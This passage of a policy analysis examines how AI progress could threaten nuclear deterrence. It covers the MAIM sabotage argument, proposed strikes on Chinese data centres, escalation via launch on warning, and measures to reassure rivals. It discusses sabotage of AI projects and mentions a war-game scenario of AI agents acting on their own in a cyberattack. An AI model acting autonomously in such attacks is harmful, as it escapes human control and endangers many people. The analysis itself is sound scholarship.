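The window of vulnerability, as defined earlier, is the time a state needs to notice a threat plus the time it needs to build a countermeasure, minus the time its rival needs to build the threat. An attack can lengthen this window by delaying countermeasures that depend on AI, but it can also shorten it by making the government more alert to threats.

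The table uses the same illustrative times as before and assumes that the struck state starts preparing at once. Roofed roads and new submarines do not require advanced AI, but the decoys in this example do, so the state cannot start building them until it has made up its lost progress.

| Threat and countermeasure | Outpaced state | Struck state, 1 year lost | Struck state, 9 years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
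| Better satellite software, countered with roofed roads | 1.75 years | None | None |
| Sensors across an ocean, countered with AI-designed decoys | None | None | 5 years |
| Sensors across an ocean, countered with new submarines | 7 years | 5 years | 5 years |

In two of the three rows, the state that is attacked is better off than the one that falls behind, because it does not go two years without noticing the danger. This is somewhat optimistic, because the government would know from an attack that it had an enemy, but not that the enemy was learning to track its missiles. It might spend the next two years guarding data centres instead of hiding launchers.

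The decoy row shows how a lasting loss could matter. A one-year delay opens no window, but losing nine years of progress opens a five-year window. The state could still avoid that window by building simpler decoys that do not need AI.

A short setback would be much more serious if AI greatly accelerated military research. Pruet and colleagues imagined undersea sensing advancing ten times faster. At that pace, a state that lost one year would miss ten years of progress at the old rate. This is the best reason to think that even a brief loss could endanger a deterrent. But the rival would still have to manufacture its new sensors and deploy them across an ocean, and the attacked state could use that time to recover.

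### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) makes the best-known argument that states will attack each other's AI projects. They argue that rivals will sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole control of the most powerful AI. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction (MAD). They think it already exists, because AI projects are relatively easy to spy on and damage.

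They describe a ladder of increasingly serious attacks:

1. Spying on AI developers.
2. Hidden sabotage, such as stealing a model or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Attacks on many data centres, or threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary, but note that no state can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. They recommend building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

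#### What it assumes about nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that advanced AI might expose submarines, locate mobile launchers or make missile defence effective, but they do not calculate whether the necessary sensors could work. In more detailed studies, Stefanick and Sanchez are much more sceptical about exposing submarines.

They also write that MAIM "does not displace MAD", because it adds a second weakness that both sides share. This is consistent if rivals sabotage the AI before it can threaten their nuclear forces. But a working nuclear deterrent also helps protect a state's AI, since an attacker cannot be sure how a nuclear-armed victim would respond to heavy bombing. Mueller thinks the American and Chinese arsenals may do much to discourage large attacks. They would not discourage attacks below some level of damage, and he expects both sides to be unsure where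 that level is.

#### The reply from RAND

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded within days in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr later summarised their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argued that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also saw no obvious point when a state should attack, and doubted that spies could report a rival's progress reliably enough to justify a war. Finally, they argued that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could then block the attack, which would give states a reason to race.

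The objection about hundreds of targets is convincing if the attacker wants to destroy an entire AI industry. Stopping a single project might take only a few hackers, but the delay would be much shorter. The easiest attacks are the least likely to cause a lasting loss, unless the attacker keeps repeating them. If each attack set the victim back by six months, holding it back for ten years would take 20 attacks. With a 1% risk of war each time, the overall risk would be about 18%.

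Mazarr and his colleagues also warned that each side would study the other's AI with near-paranoid intensity, which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope to prevent this by making every state's readiness to sabotage common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. Bayes' rule partly supports this idea. If every rival would sabotage a threatening project, whether or not it planned a disarming strike, then the victim learns nothing about such a plan from the sabotage. In the earlier example, the government's estimate would stay at 10% instead of rising to 31%. But this works only if the victim agrees that its project was threatening, and a government that saw its AI as a defence or a business probably would not.

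MAIM mainly describes a lagging state attacking a leading one. The victim would lose its lead, but it would have little new reason to fear for its nuclear forces unless the damage put it far behind. Retaliation in kind might not deter such an attack, because the lagging state has less AI capability to lose. Mueller, citing the RAND reply, compares that state to a chess player happy to trade a rook for the opponent's queen.

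The lagging state would fear more for its nuclear deterrent if the leading state attacked it. Mueller mentions that a state that already had AGI might attack to preserve its advantage. He also thinks that China might prefer to let the United States build AGI first and then copy it, which would give Chinese leaders a reason not to attack American AI.

### The proposal to plan for strikes on China

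In August 2026, Jacob Stokes, a former White House official at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, wrote that the United States should consider extreme measures if China came close to AGI first. These included military strikes on the data centres that train and run the system, possibly before China had completed it. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that American officials rehearse a possible intervention against Chinese work on AGI, to learn when and how they might act.

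Stokes wants American agencies to work out in advance which sites they would attack, with which weapons, and how likely the strikes would be to start a general war. He also discusses other options, such as cyberattacks and stealing the technology. William Hartung, an arms analyst in Washington, called it the height of recklessness to bomb data centres because of how China might use them in the future.

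Stokes's own analysis also weakens the case for a strike. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. He adds that AGI may arrive gradually and without outsiders noticing. In that case, American leaders could easily strike too early, at a system that posed no danger, or too late to stop one that did.

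If such a strike succeeded, China could lose a lead it had just gained and end up well behind. Its leaders would know who had attacked them, and they would still rely partly on mobile launchers that the United States was trying to track. They would have far more reason to expect a disarming strike than if American companies had built better models. But Stokes recommended that the government prepare for a possible decision, and his proposal is not American policy.

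### Does Posen's argument carry over?

In Posen's account, inadvertent escalation requires a conventional war in which one side's ordinary operations destroy or blind part of the other's nuclear forces. The other side may take this for the start of a disarming strike and use nuclear weapons before it loses more of them. In a war in the 1980s, for example, an American submarine hunting Soviet attack submarines might have mistakenly sunk a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles.

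An attack on AI alone would do no immediate damage to nuclear forces, and such damage is the central part of this mechanism. After a strike on its data centres, China would still have its mobile launchers, missile submarines and silos, and its warning sensors and command systems would still work. It would gain nothing by firing immediately, because its missiles would be just as usable a month later.

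The attacked state's only remaining motive for nuclear war is to prevent a future danger, as it is for a state that has fallen behind. Nuclear war is no more attractive to the attacked state, although the attack may have made that danger seem more likely.

Posen's point about misreading does apply to attacks on AI. An attacker might want only to stop a dangerous AI project, but the victim might conclude that a disarming strike would come next. Commanders in the war Posen describes might have hours to correct such a mistake, while governments would have months or years after an attack on AI alone. The attacker could use that time to explain the attack, but the victim could also find more reasons for suspicion.

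His full mechanism would apply again if AI and nuclear forces shared infrastructure. A data centre might process warning data as well as train commercial models, or its power plant might also supply a command post. The US military uses Amazon's cloud to run the unclassified version of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, so commercial sites already do some military work. There is no public evidence that the Iranian strikes affected any nuclear system.

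An attack could also immediately make nuclear forces easier to find if they relied on AI to plan decoy movements or protect their communications. This would matter only if the rival could already track those forces well enough to exploit the lapse. A government could reduce the risk cheaply by keeping copies of the software, and the chips to run it, at its missile bases.

In a wider war, the victim might not be able to separate an attack on its AI from the rest of the fighting. Mueller notes that if China and the United States fought over Taiwan, either might attack the other's AI for reasons that had little to do with AI. Such an attack would probably be accompanied by strikes on radars, airfields and ports, some of which also serve nuclear forces. Posen's argument would then apply directly, but mainly because of the damaged radars and bases, and it would apply even if every data centre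 survived.

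## What forms could escalation take when nothing forces a quick decision?

A government that fears for its deterrent over the next decade has many options, most of which stop far short of war. Most of the violent ones do little to protect its submarines and launchers. The greatest danger of nuclear war probably comes from a milder option, preparing to fire missiles sooner, because it leaves the government less time to think in a later crisis.

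| Response | Effect on the feared exposure | Main risk | Effect of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build more weapons | More of them survive a strike | An arms race | Less useful, because building takes years |
| Launch on warning, or let commanders fire without new orders | A first strike is less likely to prevent retaliation | A mistaken or unauthorised launch | More tempting, as slower measures run out of time |
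| Attack satellites or undersea sensors | Blinds the rival for a while | The rival thinks a war has begun | More useful, because it pays off mainly in a crisis |
| Secretly sabotage the rival's AI | Delays the threat | Discovery and retaliation | Less useful once the rival has trained and copied its systems |
| Openly strike AI infrastructure | Delays the threat, perhaps for longer | War between nuclear powers | Less useful as the rival spreads out its data centres |
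| Threaten nuclear war to obtain limits on AI | Removes the threat if the rival complies | Neither side backs down | Less credible as the deterrent weakens |
| Use nuclear weapons first | Almost none | Nuclear retaliation | Little, because the rival can retaliate either way |

### Building more weapons

Governments already favour this response, though mostly for reasons other than AI. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) finds that nuclear-armed states are responding to growing risks by investing in deterrence rather than cooperation. In March 2026, for example, President Emmanuel Macron disclosed a plan to enlarge France's arsenal, partly to make other European states more secure.

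Just building more mobile launchers is a poor response to better tracking. If a rival can destroy 90% of a state's 100 launchers, ten survive. If the rival becomes able to destroy 99%, the state needs 1,000 launchers for ten to survive. New silos avoid this problem because they do not rely on hiding.

A missile build-up has to start years before the danger arrives. The rival may also be unable to tell whether the new missiles are for retaliation or a first strike, and may build more of its own.

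### Preparing to fire sooner

Launch on warning protects missiles that a rival can already find, in silos or garrisons. It protects missile submarines less, because an attack submarine following one could sink it without setting off any national warning system.

States that lack the satellites and radars needed for launch on warning might instead give commanders advance authority to fire if they lose contact with the capital. This makes it harder to prevent retaliation by killing the leadership, but it does not make the weapons harder to find. It also increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war. If each person with authority to fire has a one in 10,000 chance per year of doing so wrongly, the risk over 20 years is 0.2% with one leader and about 4% with 20 commanders.

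A government could also automate the decision to retaliate. Rendall and colleagues think this might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind, even though several nations have promised to keep people in control. Automation makes the threat of retaliation more credible, but a machine that nobody can overrule may act on a false alarm.

All these measures can look defensive, because a government can adopt them without attacking anyone. They are also quick to adopt once the equipment exists. Building a new submarine takes a decade, but a government can change its launch orders in days. If the government ignores the danger for years, these may be the only measures it still has time to take.

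### Blinding the rival's sensors

A state would gain little by attacking satellites in peacetime, although doing so would directly reduce its launchers' exposure. In the earlier example, a launcher needed 60 shelters along 300 km of road when satellites passed every five minutes. If the state destroyed half the satellites and the rest still passed at regular intervals, the launcher would need only 30. The state could get the same protection without an attack by building 30 more shelters.

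The attack would be more useful in a crisis, when the state wanted to move its launchers out of their garrisons unseen. But that is also when the rival would be most likely to mistake it for the start of a war, especially if it also feared for its missile-warning satellites. In 2018 the United States listed attacks on its warning and command systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead it to use nuclear weapons.

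Undersea sensors are easier to attack discreetly. A ship's crew can drag its anchor across a cable and claim it was an accident, and repairs may take weeks. That could be long enough for a few submarines to slip through a strait. Cutting the cable would not stop the rival from improving its software, and the rival could respond by laying several cables or leaving sensors that store their recordings.

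### Sabotaging the rival's AI

Sabotage fits the motive for preventive action better than an attack on nuclear forces does. A frightened government wants to stop its rival from gaining a future capability that AI development might produce. It can sabotage an AI project in peacetime, often without killing anyone, and may be able to deny responsibility.

Attempting sabotage can also have little downside. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller points out that a low chance of success deters an attacker only if trying has some downside. A government might therefore attempt many cyberattacks that it expects to fail.

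Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to show how sabotage could become routine. In the first model, the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each country gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 2 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 1. Each country does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 instead of 3. Root finds that adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of a preemptive strike to the model makes the rivalry more unstable.

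Repeated rounds often help players cooperate, because each can punish the other for cheating. That may not work in an AI race if the loser of one round can no longer punish the winner. But Root's result depends on the assumed payoffs, and holding back may be the better choice if sabotage carries a serious risk of nuclear war.

#### Why it loses value with time

Sabotage does the most damage before the rival has finished training a capable system, when ruining a training run could set the rival back by months. Once training is complete, the rival can copy the model to other sites. Sending a two-terabyte model over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 27 minutes. If an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each copy, and the attempts are independent, its chance of destroying all of them is 59% with five copies and 12% with twenty.

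The attacker could still damage the chips that run the model, but this becomes less useful over time. Once the rival has used AI to design a better sensor, it keeps the blueprints even if it loses the chips. After it builds the sensor, setting back its AI may slow the next improvement, but the rival will still have the sensor.

Waiting helps a frightened government learn whether the danger is real, but it also gives the rival time to train AI systems and copy them. CNAS divides the race into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. Sabotage would be most useful in the first two phases, if a government could tell when they were ending.

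Sabotage would always have some use, since developers keep training new models, but a government that relied on it would have to keep attacking. The Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them within months.

A government might instead secretly corrupt the rival's tracking software so that it fails in a war. This could work even after the rival has trained its models. But a rival that doesn't know its software is broken may still believe that a disarming strike would succeed, so the sabotage would protect the state's ability to retaliate without deterring the attack. Rendall and colleagues warn more generally that secret cyberattacks could lead a state to enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems.

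### Open strikes and nuclear threats

Open strikes on data centres could cause a longer delay than hacking, but they would be hard for a weaker state to carry out. China has few conventional weapons that can reach the American mainland. If it fired a long-range missile with a conventional warhead at a data centre in Virginia, the United States could not tell from its sensors whether the warhead was nuclear. Taiwan's chip plants are much closer, but attacking them would hurt China too and might start the war it wanted to avoid.

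A state could instead use its nuclear weapons as leverage while they still worked. It might threaten nuclear war unless its rival stopped certain research or dismantled a sensor network. If the rival agreed, the danger to the state's deterrent would end without any fighting.

The rival has nuclear weapons too, however, so carrying out the threat could be suicidal. The state would have to rely on a smaller threat, such as an alert that slightly raises the risk of war. In the earlier example, the future is worth 10, a nuclear war would mean a loss of 50, and the declining state has a 20% chance of losing its entire half share. Removing that danger is worth 1 to the declining state, so it should accept up to a 2% risk of nuclear war to get a deal. But the rival would be giving up a 20% chance of gaining that half share, and that chance is also worth 1. The rival should accept the same risk to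 avoid a deal, so the threat gives neither side an advantage.

The deal would also be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would struggle to show that no laboratory was using ordinary AI models to improve sonar software. Another weakness of a precise demand is that a rival can safely go right up to the red line. And a government that makes such a threat reveals that it doubts its own deterrent.

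This option becomes less credible as the rival's tracking improves, so the government has a reason to use it early. But it would then be risking war over research that might never produce a usable sensor.

### Why a nuclear first strike solves little

If the weaker side started a nuclear war to avoid being disarmed later, its rival could still retaliate. China does not have enough warheads to aim two at each of the 400 American missiles in silos. Russia does, but neither country can reliably find American missile submarines at sea, each of which carries roughly 90 warheads.

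The state's weakness in AI makes this problem worse. It fears the rival's tracking partly because it cannot track forces as well itself, so it is unlikely to find the rival's hidden forces. Waiting would not help, and neither would attacking early, because the rival could already retaliate with a second strike.

The argument is weaker when the rival's own forces are vulnerable. India, for example, has only about 12 warheads for submarines, so Pakistan might expect a first strike on India to limit retaliation more than a Chinese first strike on the United States would. Pakistan would still have to find India's mobile launchers, and India could destroy Pakistani cities even if only a few of them survived.

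A state could directly reduce the exposure by being the first to use a nuclear weapon, detonating it in space. A nuclear explosion there can damage many satellites at once, as the American test Starfish Prime did in 1962. American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which Russia denied. Such an attack might disable a network of hundreds of satellites that ordinary weapons could not destroy quickly enough. But it would also damage the satellites of the attacker and of neutral countries, and the rival, whose submarines would be unharmed, might respond with nuclear weapons.

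### How likely is a deliberate preventive attack?

Burdette and Demelash assessed the risk of preventive war in three scenarios. They concluded that war was unlikely, but that it was more likely if a state was trying to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than if it was trying to stop another state from gaining one. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. They study its political effects and leave aside whether it will arrive.

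Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the four main variables from a later version of the study. Applied to a state that fears for its nuclear deterrent, they point in different directions:

- **The expected shift in power.** Losing a deterrent would be a huge shift, and perhaps a lasting one, but the state cannot be sure that it will happen.
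- **How well an attack would work.** Sabotage might bring only a short delay, and a larger attack would have to hit many targets.
- **What an attack would cost.** Against a nuclear-armed rival, the cost could be national destruction.
- **Whether conflict seems inevitable.** Leaders are more likely to attack if they expect the rival to fight them, or make intolerable demands, once it is stronger.

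The third variable does most to explain why war is unlikely. It restrains small acts of sabotage much less.

The finding about monopolies suggests that the state ahead is more likely to attack. This may be because a state with AGI already knows what the technology can do, while a state trying to stop a rival has to act on a forecast. The state ahead may also expect its lead to protect it from retaliation. A state that has fallen behind therefore has reason to fear an attack, but also reason not to start one.

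The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same two conclusions but words the second more broadly. The working paper compared the likelihood of preventive *war* in the two situations, while the later abstract compares preventive *attacks*, which can be single strikes that never become wars. The abstract still says only that war is unlikely and doesn't say how likely a smaller attack would be.

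According to the later version, as Clark quotes it, the risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, leaders are more likely to think they can catch up. Clark sees a dilemma here, because experts who convince leaders that AI is extremely powerful may also make them more willing to attack.

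#### What leaders believe

Mueller similarly argues, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that the actual rate of progress towards AGI matters less for deterrence than what leaders believe about it. A state might attack because it wrongly thought its rival was about to disarm it, or ignore a real danger because it did not believe in it. Mueller adds that fearful leaders would use force only if they also decided that it would improve their situation.

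Other contributors disagree about when a state's beliefs would be most dangerous. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, worries more about a long period in which nobody knows what the other side's AI can do, and thinks faster and more open progress might be safer. If she is right, fear that builds slowly could itself be dangerous, because governments would have years to misjudge each other.

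There is little evidence that Chinese leaders currently hold such beliefs. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premise that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence. But according to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts see no such moment approaching and expect a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr thinks this could change if one country seemed about to cross a decisive threshold.

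Exercises run by RAND show how much such beliefs could affect decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series in which participants advised the US government after a simulated AGI breakthrough. Those who believed that the first country to get AGI would have an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Another *Infinite Potential* report, on a "robot insurgency", describes a simulated global cyberattack in which participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or AI agents acting on their own.

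These exercises put American advisers under pressure after a sudden event, so they reveal little about how Chinese or Russian leaders would handle a slow decline. They do suggest that secret sabotage could be dangerous even when the saboteur wants to avoid war, because the victim may blame the wrong country.

### How a slow fear becomes a fast crisis

Measures a government adopts over several calm years will still be in place when a crisis begins. Suppose China worries about American tracking and, over ten years, keeps more missiles ready to fire, comes to depend on launch on warning, and gives some commanders advance authority. None of this causes a war, but all of it is still in place when a crisis over Taiwan begins and a radar reports incoming missiles.

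How seriously leaders take the alarm depends on how likely they already think an attack is. Suppose the warning system always detects a real attack and has a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm on any day, or about one false alarm every 27 years. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an alarm is real.

| Situation | Leaders' estimate of an attack that day | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
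| Calm period | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| Crisis, leaders trust their deterrent | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| Crisis, leaders think the rival can disarm them | 1 in 1,000 | 91% |

The radar shows the same thing in every row. In the last row, leaders are more inclined to believe it because they think the rival has more to gain from attacking.

Their fear also makes it harder to wait. Leaders who are sure their submarines will survive can wait to see whether any warheads land, even if they think the alarm is 91% likely to be real. But if a fear that developed over ten years has led them to think the rival has located those submarines, they may face use-it-or-lose-it pressure, believing they have to fire within minutes or lose the chance.

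A crisis would also give each side more chances to misread the other. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door simulation of a crisis between the two countries. The American team thought it was showing restraint, but the Chinese team interpreted its actions as preparations for combat. If the Chinese team had also believed that American AI was tracking its missiles, it would have had another reason to expect an attack.

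Taiwan is a particularly dangerous place for such a crisis. Rendall and colleagues expect the AI race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. The United States would probably also increase its surveillance of Chinese forces just as China was deciding whether to move its launchers out of their garrisons.

### Is the indirect route more plausible than preventive war?

Preventive war requires leaders to attack knowing that their rival can retaliate. On the indirect route to nuclear war, leaders only choose a riskier posture during a calm period. They decide to launch much later, when they may believe that an attack has already begun.

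Suppose there is a 50% chance that fear of AI leads a government to rely on firing quickly, and a 30% chance of a serious crisis in the next 20 years. Suppose also that, in such a crisis, this posture has a 2% chance of causing a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened. The indirect route then adds a risk of 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.02, or 0.3%. Preventive war would be the smaller danger only if the chance of leaders choosing it in those 20 years were below about 0.3%.

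Nobody knows the true figures, so this calculation cannot settle the question, but past events suggest that the indirect route is more likely. Governments that feared for their second strike have shortened their launch times and partly automated retaliation. Serious crises and false alarms have each happened several times. Of the steps on that route, only a mistaken launch has never happened. By contrast, no nuclear-armed government has ever taken the direct route of starting a preventive war to save its deterrent.

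On the indirect route, leaders could deliberately order a launch because they had misread a warning, and their earlier decisions would have left them little time to discover the mistake. In his chapter, Mueller says there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. This possible objection does not rule out the indirect route, because leaders would have chosen to launch.

A more serious difficulty is that AI may add little to an existing danger. China, for example, seems to be moving towards launch on warning for other reasons. If it would adopt that posture anyway, fear of AI would not be responsible for all of the resulting risk. Fear of AI could still add to the risk by making leaders doubt the submarines and mobile launchers that would otherwise let them wait before launching.

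The same fear could make a crisis safer if a government acts on it early. Decoys, covered roads and better-protected submarines give leaders a reason not to fire on the first warning. A government that dismisses the danger for years has no motive for preventive war during that time, but if it then becomes alarmed, it may only have time to change its launch orders.

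## Could the state ahead in AI calm the fear?

The state ahead could probably calm its rival's fear somewhat, but more by limiting hardware that the rival can see than by promising restraint. Even a sincere promise never to attempt a disarming strike would leave a commitment problem, because the promise may not bind the state once it is much stronger, and other leaders may be in office by then.

### Why a promise is hard to believe

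Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made such threats easy. They identify two obstacles. The power-shift problem is that a penalty large enough to restrain a country today may be too small once AI has made that country far richer and stronger. The type-shift problem is that a country's intentions can change, because its leaders leave office or new power changes what they want.

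A state can try to make its promise believable by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of costly signal.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Does it reassure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break | Only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking it |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Paying researchers to make AI obey published limits | Hardly at all |
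| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continuing to pay for that research | Hardly at all |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money by keeping its promise | Leaving valuable assets with a third party | Only if the assets are valuable enough |

The second and third signals fail for the same reason. A government that secretly planned to disarm its rival would gain even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack, so it would be just as willing to send those signals.

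For the fourth signal, Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. They admit that this is far outside what governments would consider today.

They also discuss foreclosure guarantees, which would remove the option of attacking altogether. For example, the United States might build only AI systems that could not help design a disarming weapon, or that always refused to. Its rivals would have to believe that the systems they knew about had this limit and that the United States had no secret ones. Even then, ordinary scientific research with AI might produce the better sensors that the rivals feared.

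### A worked example

In Patell and Guest's model of tying hands, the leading state may be peaceful or aggressive, and its rival cannot tell which. The leading state promises not to use a decisive advantage against its rival, and accepts a penalty *m* if it breaks that promise. The rival then either attacks, in which case each side loses *c*, or waits, in which case the leading state gains the advantage. An aggressive leading state that used the advantage would gain V_D minus *m*, and its rival would lose V_B.

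An aggressive state keeps its promise only if:

m ≥ V_D

In the earlier example, each state had a half share of a future worth 10. The leading state would gain 5 by taking its rival's share, so the penalty would have to be at least 5. A penalty of 1 from a damaged reputation would be far too small.

With a smaller penalty, the rival has to rely on the leading state's intentions. If *p* is the chance that its leaders will be aggressive when the time comes, waiting costs the rival pV_B on average. It therefore keeps the peace only if:

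p ≤ c / V_B

Suppose the rival could lose its whole share, worth 5, and is considering sabotage with a 1% risk of starting a nuclear war. If it would lose 50 in such a war, its average loss from the sabotage is 0.5. The rival will hold back if it thinks the chance of aggressive leaders is 10% or less, assuming the sabotage would end the danger. If the sabotage would only halve the danger, the limit rises to 20%.

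Patell and Guest apply the second condition to a state that has already tied its hands. But a penalty large enough to restrain aggressive leaders would restrain them whenever they took office, so a change of leaders matters only when the penalty is too small. They think damage to a country's reputation is likely to be too small a penalty.

### Why doubt makes restraint easier

In the model, the leading state is certain to gain a decisive advantage. Real rivals may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will gain it, or that the United States would use it to destroy them. Patell and Guest conclude that it is hard to convince rivals of the leading state's restraint when they are certain of the danger, but much easier when they have these doubts.

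Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it, and a 50% chance that it would then use it. The overall danger is 12.5%. To bring this down to the 10% limit, the United States has to lower only the rival's last estimate, from 50% to 40%. If the rival were certain of the first two, the United States would have to lower the last estimate from 50% to 10%.

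Modest measures might achieve the smaller reduction. Patell and Guest suggest holding regular talks, appointing senior officials with a record of restraint, and giving Congress a stronger role in any decision to strike first. They warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons could backfire by creating the impression that such weapons were coming. If the rival expects to catch up, the measures may need to work for only a few years.

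But their definition of restraint covers only a rival's survival. A leading state could keep a promise of such restraint and still use its advantage to demand concessions, which Fearon's declining state fights to avoid.

### Why neither side can prove what it can track

A state that can track its rival's missiles has good reason to hide that ability. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes how the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines very successfully in the 1960s and kept this secret. After a spy ring exposed the tracking, the Soviet Union took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover some of its ability.

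Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states sometimes reveal secret capabilities in peacetime to gain a political advantage. They are more likely to do so if they could replace the capability and the rival would struggle to counter it. In 1983, for example, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence communications. The interception method was not unique, and changing the Soviet communications system would have been slow and expensive.

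Software that finds mobile launchers in satellite images would usually fail the second test, because roofed roads would defeat it. The leading state would therefore want to keep the software secret.

A state without such software has the opposite problem. It cannot prove that it lacks the software, and its denials mean little because a state with the software would issue them too. Deception makes denials even less believable. Green and Long report that in the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked while feeding it false information about how they worked.

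Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, points out that a state can reveal what a weapon does while hiding the technical details. Hiding the details works less well for tracking, because a government that learned its launchers were visible could move or cover them without knowing which sensor had found them. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*, debate whether disclosure also helps a technology spread.

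Secrecy within governments makes reassurance even harder. Green and Long note that very few American officials know about all of their country's secret capabilities. An American diplomat could therefore sincerely but wrongly tell China that the United States cannot track Chinese launchers.

#### Would faster, more open progress help?

Sarah Kreps considers the ambiguous period before AGI the main danger. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that rivals could follow each other's progress and form roughly the same expectations from test results, the scale of training and signs of energy use, without publishing their models. AGI might later help both sides simulate a crisis and see how the other would interpret their actions.

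This would help a government judge whether its rival's AI was improving, but not whether that AI could find a submarine. Finding one also depends on things a mathematics test doesn't measure, such as the noise in the Barents Sea and the number of hydrophones on its floor. A shared simulation would have a similar weakness, because neither side would enter its real detection ranges or the positions of its missiles.

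Speed also has drawbacks. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that competition is already leading companies to cut corners on safety. Faster progress would also give a state that fears for its deterrent less time to build countermeasures.

The leading state can at least avoid making the uncertainty worse. Karl Mueller recommends that it not oversell the military potential of AGI to an insecure rival. The state would give up almost nothing by following this advice, though he notes that AI companies have strong reasons to oversell that potential because they want investment.

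### What could an agreement limit?

An agreement is most useful when the rival can check compliance and cheating would take years. The table applies both tests to five possible measures.

| Measure | What the rival could check | What it could not check | Why the leading state might agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit tracking satellites | Their number, orbits and radar signals | What software finds in the images | To protect its own mobile forces, if it has any |
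| Limit missile interceptors | Launches and the number in orbit | Their quality, and spares in storage | To save money and slow the rival's missile build-up |
| Keep submarine hunters out of agreed patrol zones | Ships, aircraft and some seabed sensors | Very quiet submarines | To keep the rival's missile submarines far from its coast |
| Tolerate the rival's countermeasures | Its own roofs, decoys and patrols | Whether a secret sensor defeats them | To make the rival less likely to fire on a false alarm |
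| Limit military uses of AI | Very little | Most software | To limit dangers that both sides face |

#### Satellites

A limit on satellites could preserve gaps in coverage, so that launchers would need fewer shelters. But it would also have to cover commercial and allied satellites. The United States would be reluctant to agree to one because its satellites also track ships and armies, and it has no mobile land-based missiles to protect.

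A narrower deal might ban radar scanning over agreed areas. Receivers on the ground could detect violations, since a radar satellite has to send pulses towards whatever it observes. Patell and Guest discuss a similar idea for weapons, called geofencing, in which a built-in lock stops a weapon from working in certain places. They think this is easier than a lock that allows only defensive use, because the system has to determine its location rather than who started the war. But a satellite operator could still switch the radar back on in a crisis, and cameras send out no pulses for the rival to detect.

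#### Interceptors

Interceptors are the best candidate for a formal limit. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted each side to a small number at fixed sites, and each could check the other's compliance largely by satellite. A new treaty could allow, for example, 2,000 interceptors in orbit. On the lower of the two earlier estimates, that many might stop one North Korean missile, but they would do little against a Russian or Chinese attack.

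A state would need 980 launches, at 100 interceptors per rocket, to expand from 2,000 interceptors to 100,000. Even at one launch a day, this would take more than two and a half years, and the rival could watch it happen. The treaty would therefore provide useful warning even if the leading state later withdrew from it, as the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

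#### Submarine patrol zones

Under this measure, the United States might agree not to hunt Chinese missile submarines in part of the South China Sea if the submarines stayed there. This would give it some warning time by keeping them away from its coast, where missiles they fired could arrive within minutes. But the United States would have to give up hunting attack submarines in the area too, and several other countries use or claim those waters.

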